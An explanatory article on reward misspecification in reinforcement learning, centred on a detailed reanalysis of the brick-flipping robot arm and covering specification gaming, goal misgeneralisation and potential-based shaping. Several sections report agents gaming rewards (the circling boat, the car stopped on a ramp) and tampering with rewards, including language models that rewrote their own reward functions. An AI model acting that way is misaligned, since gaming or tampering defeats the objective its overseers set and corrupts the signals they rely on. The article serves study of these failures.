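# Reward misspecification: when the reward function does not capture the objective

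## What is a reward function, and when is it misspecified?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule called the reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers have applied the method to problems ranging from Go to the control of plasma in fusion reactors, and how they now use it to teach language models mathematics and coding. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and what the person who chose it wanted. In one well-known case, a robot arm earned the reward meant for stacking toy bricks by flipping one of them over.

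### States, actions and return

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and battery level, and takes an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze.

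A policy that grabs a point now may give up ten points later, so training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually weight later rewards down by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The return depends mostly on the next reward when the discount factor γ is near 0, and counts distant rewards almost in full when γ is near 1. Because the return also depends on chance, the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

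Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point for each pile of dust it picks up and 0 for anything else. Two piles lie within reach, an episode lasts five steps, and γ is 0.9. If the robot picks up both piles and then sits still, it collects the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, for a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it can also tip a pile back out of its bin, it can pick up both piles, tip one out, pick it up again and stop. It then collects 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.729 = 2.629. No policy does better in five steps, so the optimal policy includes tipping out dust to pick it up again. If the designer subtracts 1 point for every pile tipped out, that return drops to 1.819, and the robot does better by sitting still after it has picked up both piles.

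### What the designer wants and what the designer writes

The owner of the cleaning robot wants a clean floor. That is the true objective, and a reward function that expresses it is the true reward. The robot actually trains on the specified reward, points per pile, which many papers call the proxy reward.

When designers write a reward function that differs from what they want, it is usually because what they want is hard to measure or hard to learn from. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Well-being is difficult to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch time instead.

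Sometimes a reward is misspecified because the designer never thought about a case. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses terrain, and the reward gives lava an arbitrary value. She would have penalised lava if she had thought of it. On ground without lava, her reward and the one she intended produce the same behaviour, so she would not notice the mistake there. The paper proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer intended, not as the definition of it.

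The specified reward does not need to have the same values as the true reward. If a designer doubles every reward, every return doubles, but the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference ordering of the true objective.

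That standard is demanding, since a reward can fail it by misranking two bad outcomes that no trained agent would settle on. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers only the policies that are optimal under the reward, and defines the reward as misspecified if at least one of them violates what the user expected. Suppose a maze gives 1 point for getting out and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Every policy that is sure to get out eventually is optimal, including ones that wander for an hour first. If the designer expected a quick exit, the reward is misspecified even though some optimal policies are quick.

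Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue that there may be no single true reward to recover. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has confused the two. No reward can both look right to the supervisor and lead the agent to safety. This is correct if the agent is rewarded for pressing a particular switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would avoid this problem, because the agent would learn for itself which switch leads there. The argument is stronger when a designer can't reward the outcome directly.

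Under any of these definitions, misspecification is a property of the reward function, and it may cause no harm. Pan and colleagues built nine deliberately misspecified rewards for simulated tasks such as traffic control and blood glucose management. They saw no fall in the true reward in four of the nine cases.

### A wrong optimum, or a reward that fails a particular learner

Even a reward function whose optimal policy is exactly right can be useless for training, because real learners don't always find that policy. The simplest case is a sparse reward, which an agent gets only when it completes the whole task. If the agent never completes the task by chance, its reward is always zero and it has nothing to learn from.

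In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) separate these two kinds of failure. They call a reward an invalid task specification if its optimal policy is wrong. They call it overfit if it works well in one learning setup (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) but another reward that does worse in that setup would do better across setups in general.

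Their test bed is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A designer might reasonably reward quenching thirst, since a thirsty agent must drink before it can eat. But the reward function is an invalid task specification if being hungry with thirst quenched earns as much as being fed with thirst quenched, because the optimal policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking.

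Booth and colleagues discarded rewards with that obvious flaw and trained agents on the remaining 5,196 in different learning setups. Some rewards that ranked near the top in one setup ranked near the bottom in another, and in many experiments the rankings were largely uncorrelated.

Some of these comparisons are between different discount factors. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal, so these comparisons may mix the two kinds of failure. The comparisons between learning rates (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) are easier to interpret, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a reward that only slows learning looks bad too, even if the agent eventually learns the task.

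### Hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

The term "reward hacking" is more useful when it refers only to behaviour, though people often use it loosely for anything that goes wrong with a reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it at a high level as an agent doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. This behaviour is also called specification gaming. Formal work calls a reward "hackable" when it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

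Pan and colleagues describe a learned policy that controls a car joining a highway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the specified reward uses average speed instead. They trained neural networks of different sizes on this misspecified reward, and only the larger ones exploited it. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, because the more numerous cars on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the car on the ramp stayed stopped.

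Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and they explicitly exclude gaming a reward function. Their running example is an agent that pushes objects around a grid, with a reward equal to the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Nothing is wrong with that rule, but it is implemented as a program on a computer, and an agent able to edit the program could change the minus sign to a plus and start moving rocks into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering if the agent leaves the program alone but feeds it false information about where the rocks are.

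They judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. That has since changed a little. In an experiment covered by *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, and the review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

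In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It received positive reward for the right sphere and negative reward for a wrong one, and the paper states that "there was no reward misspecification". During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and following it worked well. The researchers then replaced it with a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and kept receiving negative reward, even though it could observe its reward.

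Another example from Shah and colleagues helps show how they can tell that the reward wasn't at fault. An agent gets 1 point per apple and loses 1 per collision with a monster. It can pick up shields for protection, but they earn no points. Shah and colleagues trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, and then ran it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem without any change to the reward function.

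Checking the reward during the bad behaviour is a rough way to tell these failures apart. The car stuck on the ramp scores well under the rule its designers wrote. An agent that tampers also scores well, but its reward comes from an altered rule or false inputs. The agent following the wrong bot gets a low reward at every wrong sphere, because its reward function is correct.

The check isn't foolproof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both a misspecified reward and a misgeneralised goal, and that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as "synonymous or closely related" terms for reward hacking. The differences matter mostly when choosing a fix, since rewriting the reward function would help with the car on the ramp but not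 with the agent hoarding shields.

### Two ways to look at a loophole

Whether a loophole counts as a failure depends on what the person running the experiment wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2020) describes two perspectives. Someone developing learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise whatever reward it gets. If they use an Atari game as a benchmark, it doesn't matter whether the agent scores through a loophole. If anything, the loophole is a good sign, because the algorithm has found a novel way to reach the objective. For someone who needs a robot to stack bricks, a loophole that earns the reward without stacking them is a failure.

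The same search also produces surprises that people admire. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move so unconventional that onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and Go players have since learned from it. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. Dharna and colleagues make much the same observation six years later, after collecting 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour. AlphaGo's move was welcome because the reward was for winning, which was what everybody wanted.

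Krakovna and colleagues conclude from this that misspecification of the task causes specification gaming, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This seems plainly right for the cleaning robot. The algorithm maximized the reward it was given, and a better algorithm would tip out the dust just as readily. A worse one might never discover the trick, but the reward function would still be misspecified.

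Still, part of the claim is a matter of definition. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward function and any auxiliary rewards. They therefore call the task misspecified when a simulated walking robot exploits a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. With a specification that broad, few failures can be attributed to anything else. The claim also fits badly with the overfit rewards that Booth and colleagues found, which work with one algorithm and fail with another. The fault there lies in the combination of reward and algorithm, and changing the algorithm can be as good a fix as changing the reward.

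## What happened in the brick-stacking experiment?

The flipped brick was a side issue in the original experiment. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted to find out whether a general-purpose learning algorithm could teach a robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another, with little enough practice that the same training might be feasible on real robots. They largely succeeded, and their trained policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. The flipping happened while they were still designing the reward function, and they mention it in part of one sentence.

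### The arm and the task

The experiment took place in a physics simulator. Popov and colleagues at DeepMind modelled the simulated arm closely on a real one in their lab, a Jaco arm made by Kinova Robotics. It has nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers.

An episode has 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, so the arm has 7.5 seconds to stack the bricks. At every step the agent receives the angle and speed of each joint and the position and orientation of both bricks. It also receives the distance from each brick to the "pinch position", which is roughly where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. It then sets the speeds of all nine joints. The arm starts each episode in a random configuration, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of movements.

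To complete the full task, called Stack, the arm has to reach the first brick, grasp it, lift it and line it up with the second. The early stages affect the later ones, because a brick held at an awkward angle may be impossible to stack. Popov and colleagues therefore also trained agents on two parts of the task separately. In Grasp, both bricks start on the table, and the agent earns 1 point per step while the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table. In StackInHand, the first brick starts in the gripper, and the agent earns points once the bricks are stacked.

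The learning algorithm is an extended version of Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which trains two neural networks on stored past experience. One network chooses actions. The other estimates the return that will follow from an action, and training adjusts the first network to favor actions with higher estimates.

Popov and colleagues found that the algorithm learned much more from this experience when it updated the networks up to 40 times per simulated step, rather than once as in the original version. The original version had apparently made no progress on StackInHand after a million steps, while the first agents trained with 40 updates per step succeeded after about 200,000. The researchers also divided the work among 16 workers, which each had their own simulated arm and together trained a shared pair of networks.

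The second network bases its estimates on the arm's past experience. If the arm has never stacked a brick, the network is unlikely to assign a high value to movements that lead to a stack. This limitation explains much of what happened next.

### A reward for each stage

The simplest reward for Stack gives 1 point for each step the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This is close to the true objective, but an untrained arm moves more or less at random and is very unlikely to pick up a brick and place it on another. Agents trained on this sparse reward from the normal starting position made no progress.

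Popov and colleagues therefore added shaping rewards for the earlier stages. In the table below, z is the height of the first brick above the table. The numbers a and c lie between 0 and 1, where a grows as the hand gets closer to the first brick and c grows as that brick gets closer to its place on top of the second. The agent gets the reward in the highest row that applies.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
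|---|---|---|
| Stacked | the first brick sits on the second | 1.00 |
| Grasped | z ≥ 3 cm | 0.25 + 0.25c |
| Reached | the pinch position is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Approaching | none of the above | 0.125a |

Besides this full version, Popov and colleagues tried two simpler ones without the sliding amounts a and c. One, which they call grasp shaping, gives only 0.25 for grasping and 1.00 for stacking. The other adds 0.125 for reaching.

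The agent collects these amounts at every step, not just once when it reaches a new stage. Popov and colleagues mention that policies with an average return above 100 complete the whole task robustly. A return that high is possible only if the agent keeps earning points for a stacked brick until the episode ends.

The condition for grasping depends only on the brick's height, not on the fingers. Popov and colleagues justify this in their description of the reward, writing that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". That seems a fair assumption about a brick on a table, provided the program measures the brick's height correctly.

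### Three failures

Popov and colleagues write that "great care must be taken when defining the reward function". They mention three unexpected failures that occurred while they were designing its components, and show examples in a video.

One problem was that the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to grip the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. Any grip that lifts the brick 3 cm meets the condition for the grasping reward in the table. If the fingers covered the underside of the brick, for example, the arm would get the reward and still be unable to press the brick onto another one.

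Another failure was that the arm held the brick and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues explain that the agent would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the reward for stacking. As a made-up example, suppose the arm is holding the brick with 55 steps left and earns 0.25 per step for it. If it keeps holding on, it earns another 13.75. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for 5 steps while it lowers the brick, and then either succeeds and earns 1 for each of the remaining 50 steps, or fumbles and earns nothing more. Trying earns an average of 50 times the chance of success, which is more than 13.75 only if the arm succeeds more than 27.5% of the time. A skilled arm would therefore earn more by stacking, but an arm that is still learning earns more by holding on, so it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

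In the third failure, the agent turned the brick over and collected the reward for grasping, because the reward function used "the wrong reference point on the brick". A program has to measure an object's height at some point on the object. If that point rises when the brick turns over, the brick can meet the height condition while it is still lying on the table and the arm isn't holding anything.

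The paper doesn't specify which wrong point was used, which version of the reward the agent was training on, how many agents flipped the brick, or how long they kept doing it. The incident is good evidence that experienced researchers can make this kind of error, but it can't show how common the error is.

### Was tipping the best policy?

The arm collected the reward for grasping, but stacking would have earned four times as much per step. Tipping may therefore not have been the best policy even under the faulty reward. Whether it was depends on the task, the timing and the discount factor.

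One hypothetical policy tips the brick over at step 20 and leaves it there. Another lifts the brick at step 40 and, if the task includes stacking, completes the stack at step 100. We assume that a tipped brick counts as grasped and that rewards start on the following step. Only the timings are invented; the reward values are those of the Grasp task and of grasp shaping.

| Task and discount factor | Tip the brick | Do the job properly |
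|---|---|---|
| Grasp only, no discounting | 130 | 110 |
| Stack, no discounting | 32.5 | 65 |
| Stack, γ = 0.99 | 14.9 | 22.0 |
| Stack, γ = 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

In the Grasp task, both policies earn 1 point per step once the brick counts as lifted. Tipping earns more reward because it gets the brick to that point 20 steps earlier. This would be a plain case of a reward function with the wrong optimal policy.

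In the Stack task, tipping the brick earns 0.25 per step for 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. The proper policy earns 0.25 per step for the 60 steps in which it carries the brick and 1 per step for the last 50, or 65 in total, so the arm would lose half of its possible return by tipping. The full reward, with its sliding amounts, makes little difference to this comparison. Even if a tipped brick earned the maximum of 0.5 per step, the total would be 65, the least that the proper policy could earn.

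Discounting favours tipping, because its rewards come early. With γ at 0.99, stacking is still better. With γ at 0.95, tipping is better, because a point earned on the first step after stacking counts for only 0.6% of a point earned at the start. With these timings, the two policies break even at a γ just under 0.98. Popov and colleagues include a discount factor in their objective but don't report its value, so this calculation can't settle which policy was best in their experiment. Their trained agents also got returns above 100, so they must have stacked the bricks before step 100, which makes tipping worse by comparison.

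The arm could also do both. If it tips the brick at step 20, collects 0.25 per step for a while, and then picks the brick up and stacks it, it scores higher than the proper policy as long as the detour delays the stack by no more than 6 steps, or 0.3 seconds. Turning a brick back over probably takes longer than that, but a designer can't rule out this strategy by looking at the reward function.

Stacking earns twice as much reward as tipping, but the agent most likely tips the brick because it discovers tipping first. An arm that moves at random will bump into a brick fairly often, and some of those bumps may turn it over. Stacking takes a long chain of precise movements. Suppose that an arm halfway through training tries to stack, and that each attempt earns 65 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Tipping then earns more on average until the arm succeeds half the time, and the arm doesn't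 get much practice at stacking if it tips the brick in every episode.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) distinguishes this kind of trap from reward hacking, defined there as a clever solution that "gives more reward than the intended answer". Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and says that agents much more often get stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that is better than anything close to it but much worse than the best one.

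Irpan's example is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards. In one training run, it ended up moving along the ground on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first learned that falling forwards was better than standing still, and then that a backflip was slightly better than falling. By then, learning to move while lying down was easier than learning to get up and run. There was nothing wrong with the reward, since running on its feet would have earned more.

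Irpan classes tipping the brick as a reward hack. By the essay's definition, that is right for the Grasp task but doubtful for the Stack task, where tipping probably earned less than stacking. The case differs somewhat from the robot on its back, which was moving forwards as its designers wanted and rewarded, because tipping the brick earned credit for a grasp that never happened. This error in the reward function is present under any discount factor, and made it easy for the agent to get stuck tipping the brick.

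### What worked

Popov and colleagues got the arm to stack bricks in two ways, by using the full shaping reward and by changing where the episodes start.

When both bricks started on the table, the 0.25 reward for grasping was enough for the agents to learn to grasp, though very slowly. Adding the 0.125 for reaching made this much faster, but they still didn't get beyond grasping. They learned the whole task only with the full reward, which also rose gradually as they brought the first brick closer to its place on the second.

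This fits the account of the arm that holds the brick and never stacks it. Under the simpler rewards, an agent that has lifted the brick earns 0.25 wherever it moves the brick, so it earns nothing extra for bringing it closer to the second one. The full reward increases as the two bricks get closer, up to twice that amount.

The training was long but feasible. Agents learned the task reliably in under 10 million steps. At 50 milliseconds per step, 10 million steps take about 139 hours of arm movement, or less than 10 hours if split across 16 robots.

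Researchers can rely less on shaping rewards by changing the starting position. If the arm rarely gets near a stack by chance, they can start some episodes near one. Popov and colleagues tried two versions of this. In the simpler version, an episode starts either with both bricks on the table or with the first brick already in the gripper. This improved the results for all three shaping rewards, and some agents now learned the whole task even with grasp shaping. Agents still learned nothing from the sparse reward, which is a little surprising because agents had learned StackInHand from a sparse reward when they trained on it separately.

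The other version needs a demonstrator, either a person or an agent that already knows the task. At the start of each episode, the demonstrator works on the task for a random number of steps, from one to about as many as it needs to finish. Then the learning agent takes over, sometimes when the bricks are nearly stacked and sometimes when the arm has barely moved.

With these starting positions, the sparse reward was enough for every agent to learn a robust policy within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Training episodes lasted only 50 steps, but the researchers tested the agents on the full 150.

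This works because an agent that starts with the brick just above its place needs only a small lucky movement to stack it. After that, its second network assigns a high value to positions like that one. When the agent starts a little earlier in the task, it can aim for those positions, and so on back to the beginning. The agent never needs a reward for grasping, so it gains nothing from tipping the brick.

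This approach requires a demonstrator, which in this experiment was a controller that Popov and colleagues had trained beforehand. They had not managed to train one on the sparse reward without this kind of help, so the controller presumably learned from a shaping reward. If so, the success of the sparse reward depended partly on an earlier shaping reward, and the figure of 1 million steps excludes the controller's own training. A human demonstrator would avoid this dependence.

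Popov and colleagues tested their trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions per task. The success rate was 99.2% for Grasp, 98.2% for StackInHand and 95.5% for Stack. They report that early experiments on the physical arm generally agreed well with the simulation. The rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking all depend on the bricks' positions, which a simulator provides exactly but a real lab needs extra equipment to measure.

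### How the story changed

Most people who have heard of the brick-stacking experiment know it from retellings, which differ from the paper and from one another. The differences are small, but some change the account of what the agent was rewarded for.

Irpan's essay, an early example, says that the reward for the initial lifting motion depended on the height of the red block, defined as the vertical position of its bottom face. The policy learned to tip the block over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues mention only a wrong reference point, and Irpan doesn't say where the detail about the bottom face comes from. It may well be right, because it would explain the behaviour, but the paper's text doesn't confirm it.

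*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such incidents, cites Irpan as its source for this incident. In its version, the agent gets its reward for raising the bottom face above a certain threshold, which is consistent with the 3 cm in the paper.

The best-known version, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues, omits the threshold. There the agent is "rewarded for the height of the bottom face of the red block", which sounds as if more height brings more reward. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, which link to the post, also give the reward as the height of the bottom plane of the red brick.

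Because the reward is a fixed amount above 3 cm, a tipped brick that clears the threshold earns as much as a brick held high. The arm therefore gains nothing by lifting it high, which is harder, at least until it learns that it can go on to stack the brick. If the reward were proportional to height, the arm would do best by holding the brick as high as it could reach, and a brick lying upside down on the table would earn a small fraction of that.

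The DeepMind post adds a condition that the reward applied when the agent was "not touching the block". This doesn't fit the reward that Popov and colleagues describe, which was meant to encourage a grasp, because an arm can't grasp a brick without touching it. The condition would make more sense in a reward for the finished stack, where the arm should have let go. Krakovna and colleagues use the brick to illustrate how hard it is to specify a final outcome, but in the original experiment the faulty part was a reward for an intermediate stage, and the reward for the final outcome was a separate component. Readers of the post could easily conclude that tipping the brick earned the arm the full reward, when it earned at most the partial reward.

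The retellings also differ on how far the brick turned. Popov and colleagues write that the agent "flips the brick", Irpan writes that it tips the brick over, and in the Illinois slides the brick ends up upside down. How far it turned affects which reference points could have caused the problem. For a brick h tall and w wide, ignoring the studs on top, the table gives the height of different points when the brick is upright, on its side or upside down.

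| Point that the program measures | Upright | On its side | Upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bottom face | 0 | w/2 | h |
| Centre of the brick | h/2 | w/2 | h/2 |
| Centre of the top face | h | w/2 | 0 |
| Whichever point is lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "bottom face" is the face that rests on the table when the brick is upright, and it keeps that name even when the brick turns over and it points upwards. Its centre starts at height zero and rises when the brick is on its side or upside down, so a reward based on its height could plausibly explain why the brick was turned over. The centre of the brick would also rise if the brick were wider than it is tall and landed on its side, but not if the brick ended up upside down. The brick's lowest point stays on the table unless something lifts the whole brick.

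The agent earns the reward only if the measured point also reaches a threshold height, which is 3 cm in the published reward. The centre of the bottom face reaches this height on an upside-down brick only if h is at least 3 cm, and on a brick lying on its side only if w is at least 6 cm. A point near the edge of the bottom face can rise further, up to the full width w when the brick lies on its side. The threshold may have been different when the agent learned to flip the brick, since Popov and colleagues settled on the published reward afterwards.

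*Specification Gaming Examples* lists an older case with much the same error. In a 2008 experiment by Krcah, an evolutionary algorithm bred simulated creatures for jumping and scored them on the height of the body block that started closest to the ground. The creatures evolved a long vertical pole and flipped over, which raised that block without a jump.

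## In what ways does a reward function come to differ from the objective?

The brick reward went wrong because a program measured height at the wrong point, but many faulty rewards contain no such error. A designer can measure all the right things but weight them badly, or rely on a false assumption about the world. Extra rewards meant to speed up learning also cause many problems, although there is a safe way to add them.

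### Weights, measures and range

Pan and colleagues sort the nine faulty rewards they built into three types, which they explain with examples from road traffic. Four of the nine are misweightings, which cover everything the designer cares about but get the relative importance wrong. Suppose a city wants short commutes and low carbon emissions, and uses the cars' acceleration as its measure of emissions. If the reward deducts 1 point for each minute of commuting and 0.1 for each hard acceleration, the optimal policy will make up to ten hard accelerations to save a minute. If the city would accept only two, the penalty for a hard acceleration should have been 0.5.

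Another four are ontological misspecifications, where the reward uses a different measure for the same concept. Congestion could mean a long average commute or a low average speed. The two measures usually agree, but they diverge when a policy speeds up the highway by leaving a car stuck on the ramp.

The last of the nine is an error of scope, where the reward measures something over too narrow a range of places or times. A city that can't afford to monitor speeds on every road might monitor only the highways. A policy rewarded for highway speeds can then score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

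These types overlap a lot. One of the nine rewards, for a simulated response to COVID-19, includes health and economic costs but leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues class it as ontological, but it could just as well be a misweighting, with a weight of zero on political cost. By the same reasoning, the city that monitors only highways has given local streets a weight of zero. The labels are still useful because they suggest different repairs, since changing a weight is easy but covering the local streets takes more sensors.

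Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on whose objective it should capture. Pan and colleagues score insulin treatment for diabetes by the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They treat the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, because a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest plan. A patient who cares most about safety would consider the risk-based reward correct.

It can also be hard to tell a wrong weight from a wrong structure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, discusses a reward that added up separate components, which let a model earn points for its behaviour without answering correctly. The guide warns that adjusting the weights only moves the loophole around. This is slightly overstated, because if a correct answer earns more than all the other points together, a model that can find the answer does best by giving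 it. But on a question the model can't answer, it can still earn the other points, whatever positive weights they have.

### False assumptions about the world

Other errors come from the designer's mistaken beliefs about the environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along on its side. Distance covered is a reasonable measure of walking if the robot can move only by taking steps, but the simulator's physics also allowed it to slide.

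Krakovna and colleagues argue that this kind of software bug has counterparts outside a simulator, because the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the physics, and designers make similar assumptions about the real world. For example, someone who builds a system to optimise traffic may assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. They probably won't write this assumption down, because it never occurred to them that it might be false.

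Pan and colleagues encountered their own case in the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. They rewarded agents for surviving and for not shooting. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, and earned a high reward for surviving without shooting.

Dharna and colleagues put such cases in a separate category from gaming the training signal, but say that their categories overlap somewhat. For example, the sliding robot's designer could either fix the simulator or penalise the robot whenever anything but its feet touches the ground. Either change would make sliding a bad strategy, so whether the error was in the environment or in the reward is partly subjective.

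The brick error fits best as an ontological misspecification, because the reward function used the height of a point on the brick as a proxy for a grasp. It also involved a false assumption that the point could only rise that high if the arm was holding the brick. One could even call it an error of scope, since the measure presumably worked while the brick was upright. It was not a misweighting, because lowering the 0.25 reward for a grasp would have reduced the reward for tipping the brick and for a real grasp by the same amount.

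### When the means pay better than the end

In the brick experiment, the researchers wanted the brick grasped only as a step toward completing the task. Shaping rewards give credit for this kind of partial progress, so the agent may get more reward by repeating a step than by finishing the task.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

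The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. Going in circles therefore earned more of the specified reward than racing did, and more training would not have brought the boat to the finish line.

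Krakovna and colleagues use the boat to illustrate badly designed shaping. The targets do have the effect of shaping, since they reward a player for moving along the route. But they were part of the game's own scoring system, not something OpenAI added to help the agent learn. OpenAI's mistake was to take the score as a measure of racing, which is an ontological misspecification in Pan and colleagues' terms.

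In a 1998 case of shaping in the strict sense, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account and gives a small example of the problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper of the same name. Every step costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can collect unlimited points by repeating these two steps instead of reaching the goal.

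The bonus doesn't have to be large. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states, in which the aim is the highest average reward per step:

- The common state earns 0. When the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon).
- The intermediate state costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
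- The goal pays a large reward M, and then the agent returns to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always tries to move on averages 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent along the way, and changes the reward for the intermediate state from −1 to 1. An agent that stays there gets 1 point per step. An agent that keeps moving on averages 0.99, because after each visit to the goal it has to wait around 100 steps before it can leave the common state. The optimal policy under the new reward is therefore to stay in the intermediate state forever, which has a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. The reward that causes this is only 1% as large as the reward for the goal.

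Marklund and colleagues trace the problem to two features of the environment. The agent can't often return to the high-reward state, and it can easily stay in a state that leads there but is worth little in itself. The brick-stacking task lacks the first feature, because a stacked brick keeps earning 1 point per step until the episode ends. An arm that can stack quickly therefore earns more by stacking than by collecting 0.25 per step.

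Designers often use shaping anyway. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox found shaping rewards, such as one for staying near the centre of the lane, in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues worked out the full reward function for eight of those papers. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

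Knox's general advice is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." This is sound but can be hard to follow. Agents rewarded only for stacked bricks made no progress from the normal starting position, so their designers had to help them.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In the 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to give an agent hints without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

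F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, this is roughly the change in potential. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state.

The proof takes only a few lines if one adds up the extra rewards over an episode. For an episode of three steps, which starts in state s₀ and ends in state s₃, the discounted sum is:

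[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels, and the potential of s₂ cancels in the same way. After n steps, this telescoping sum leaves only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't change Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their entire ranking is unchanged.

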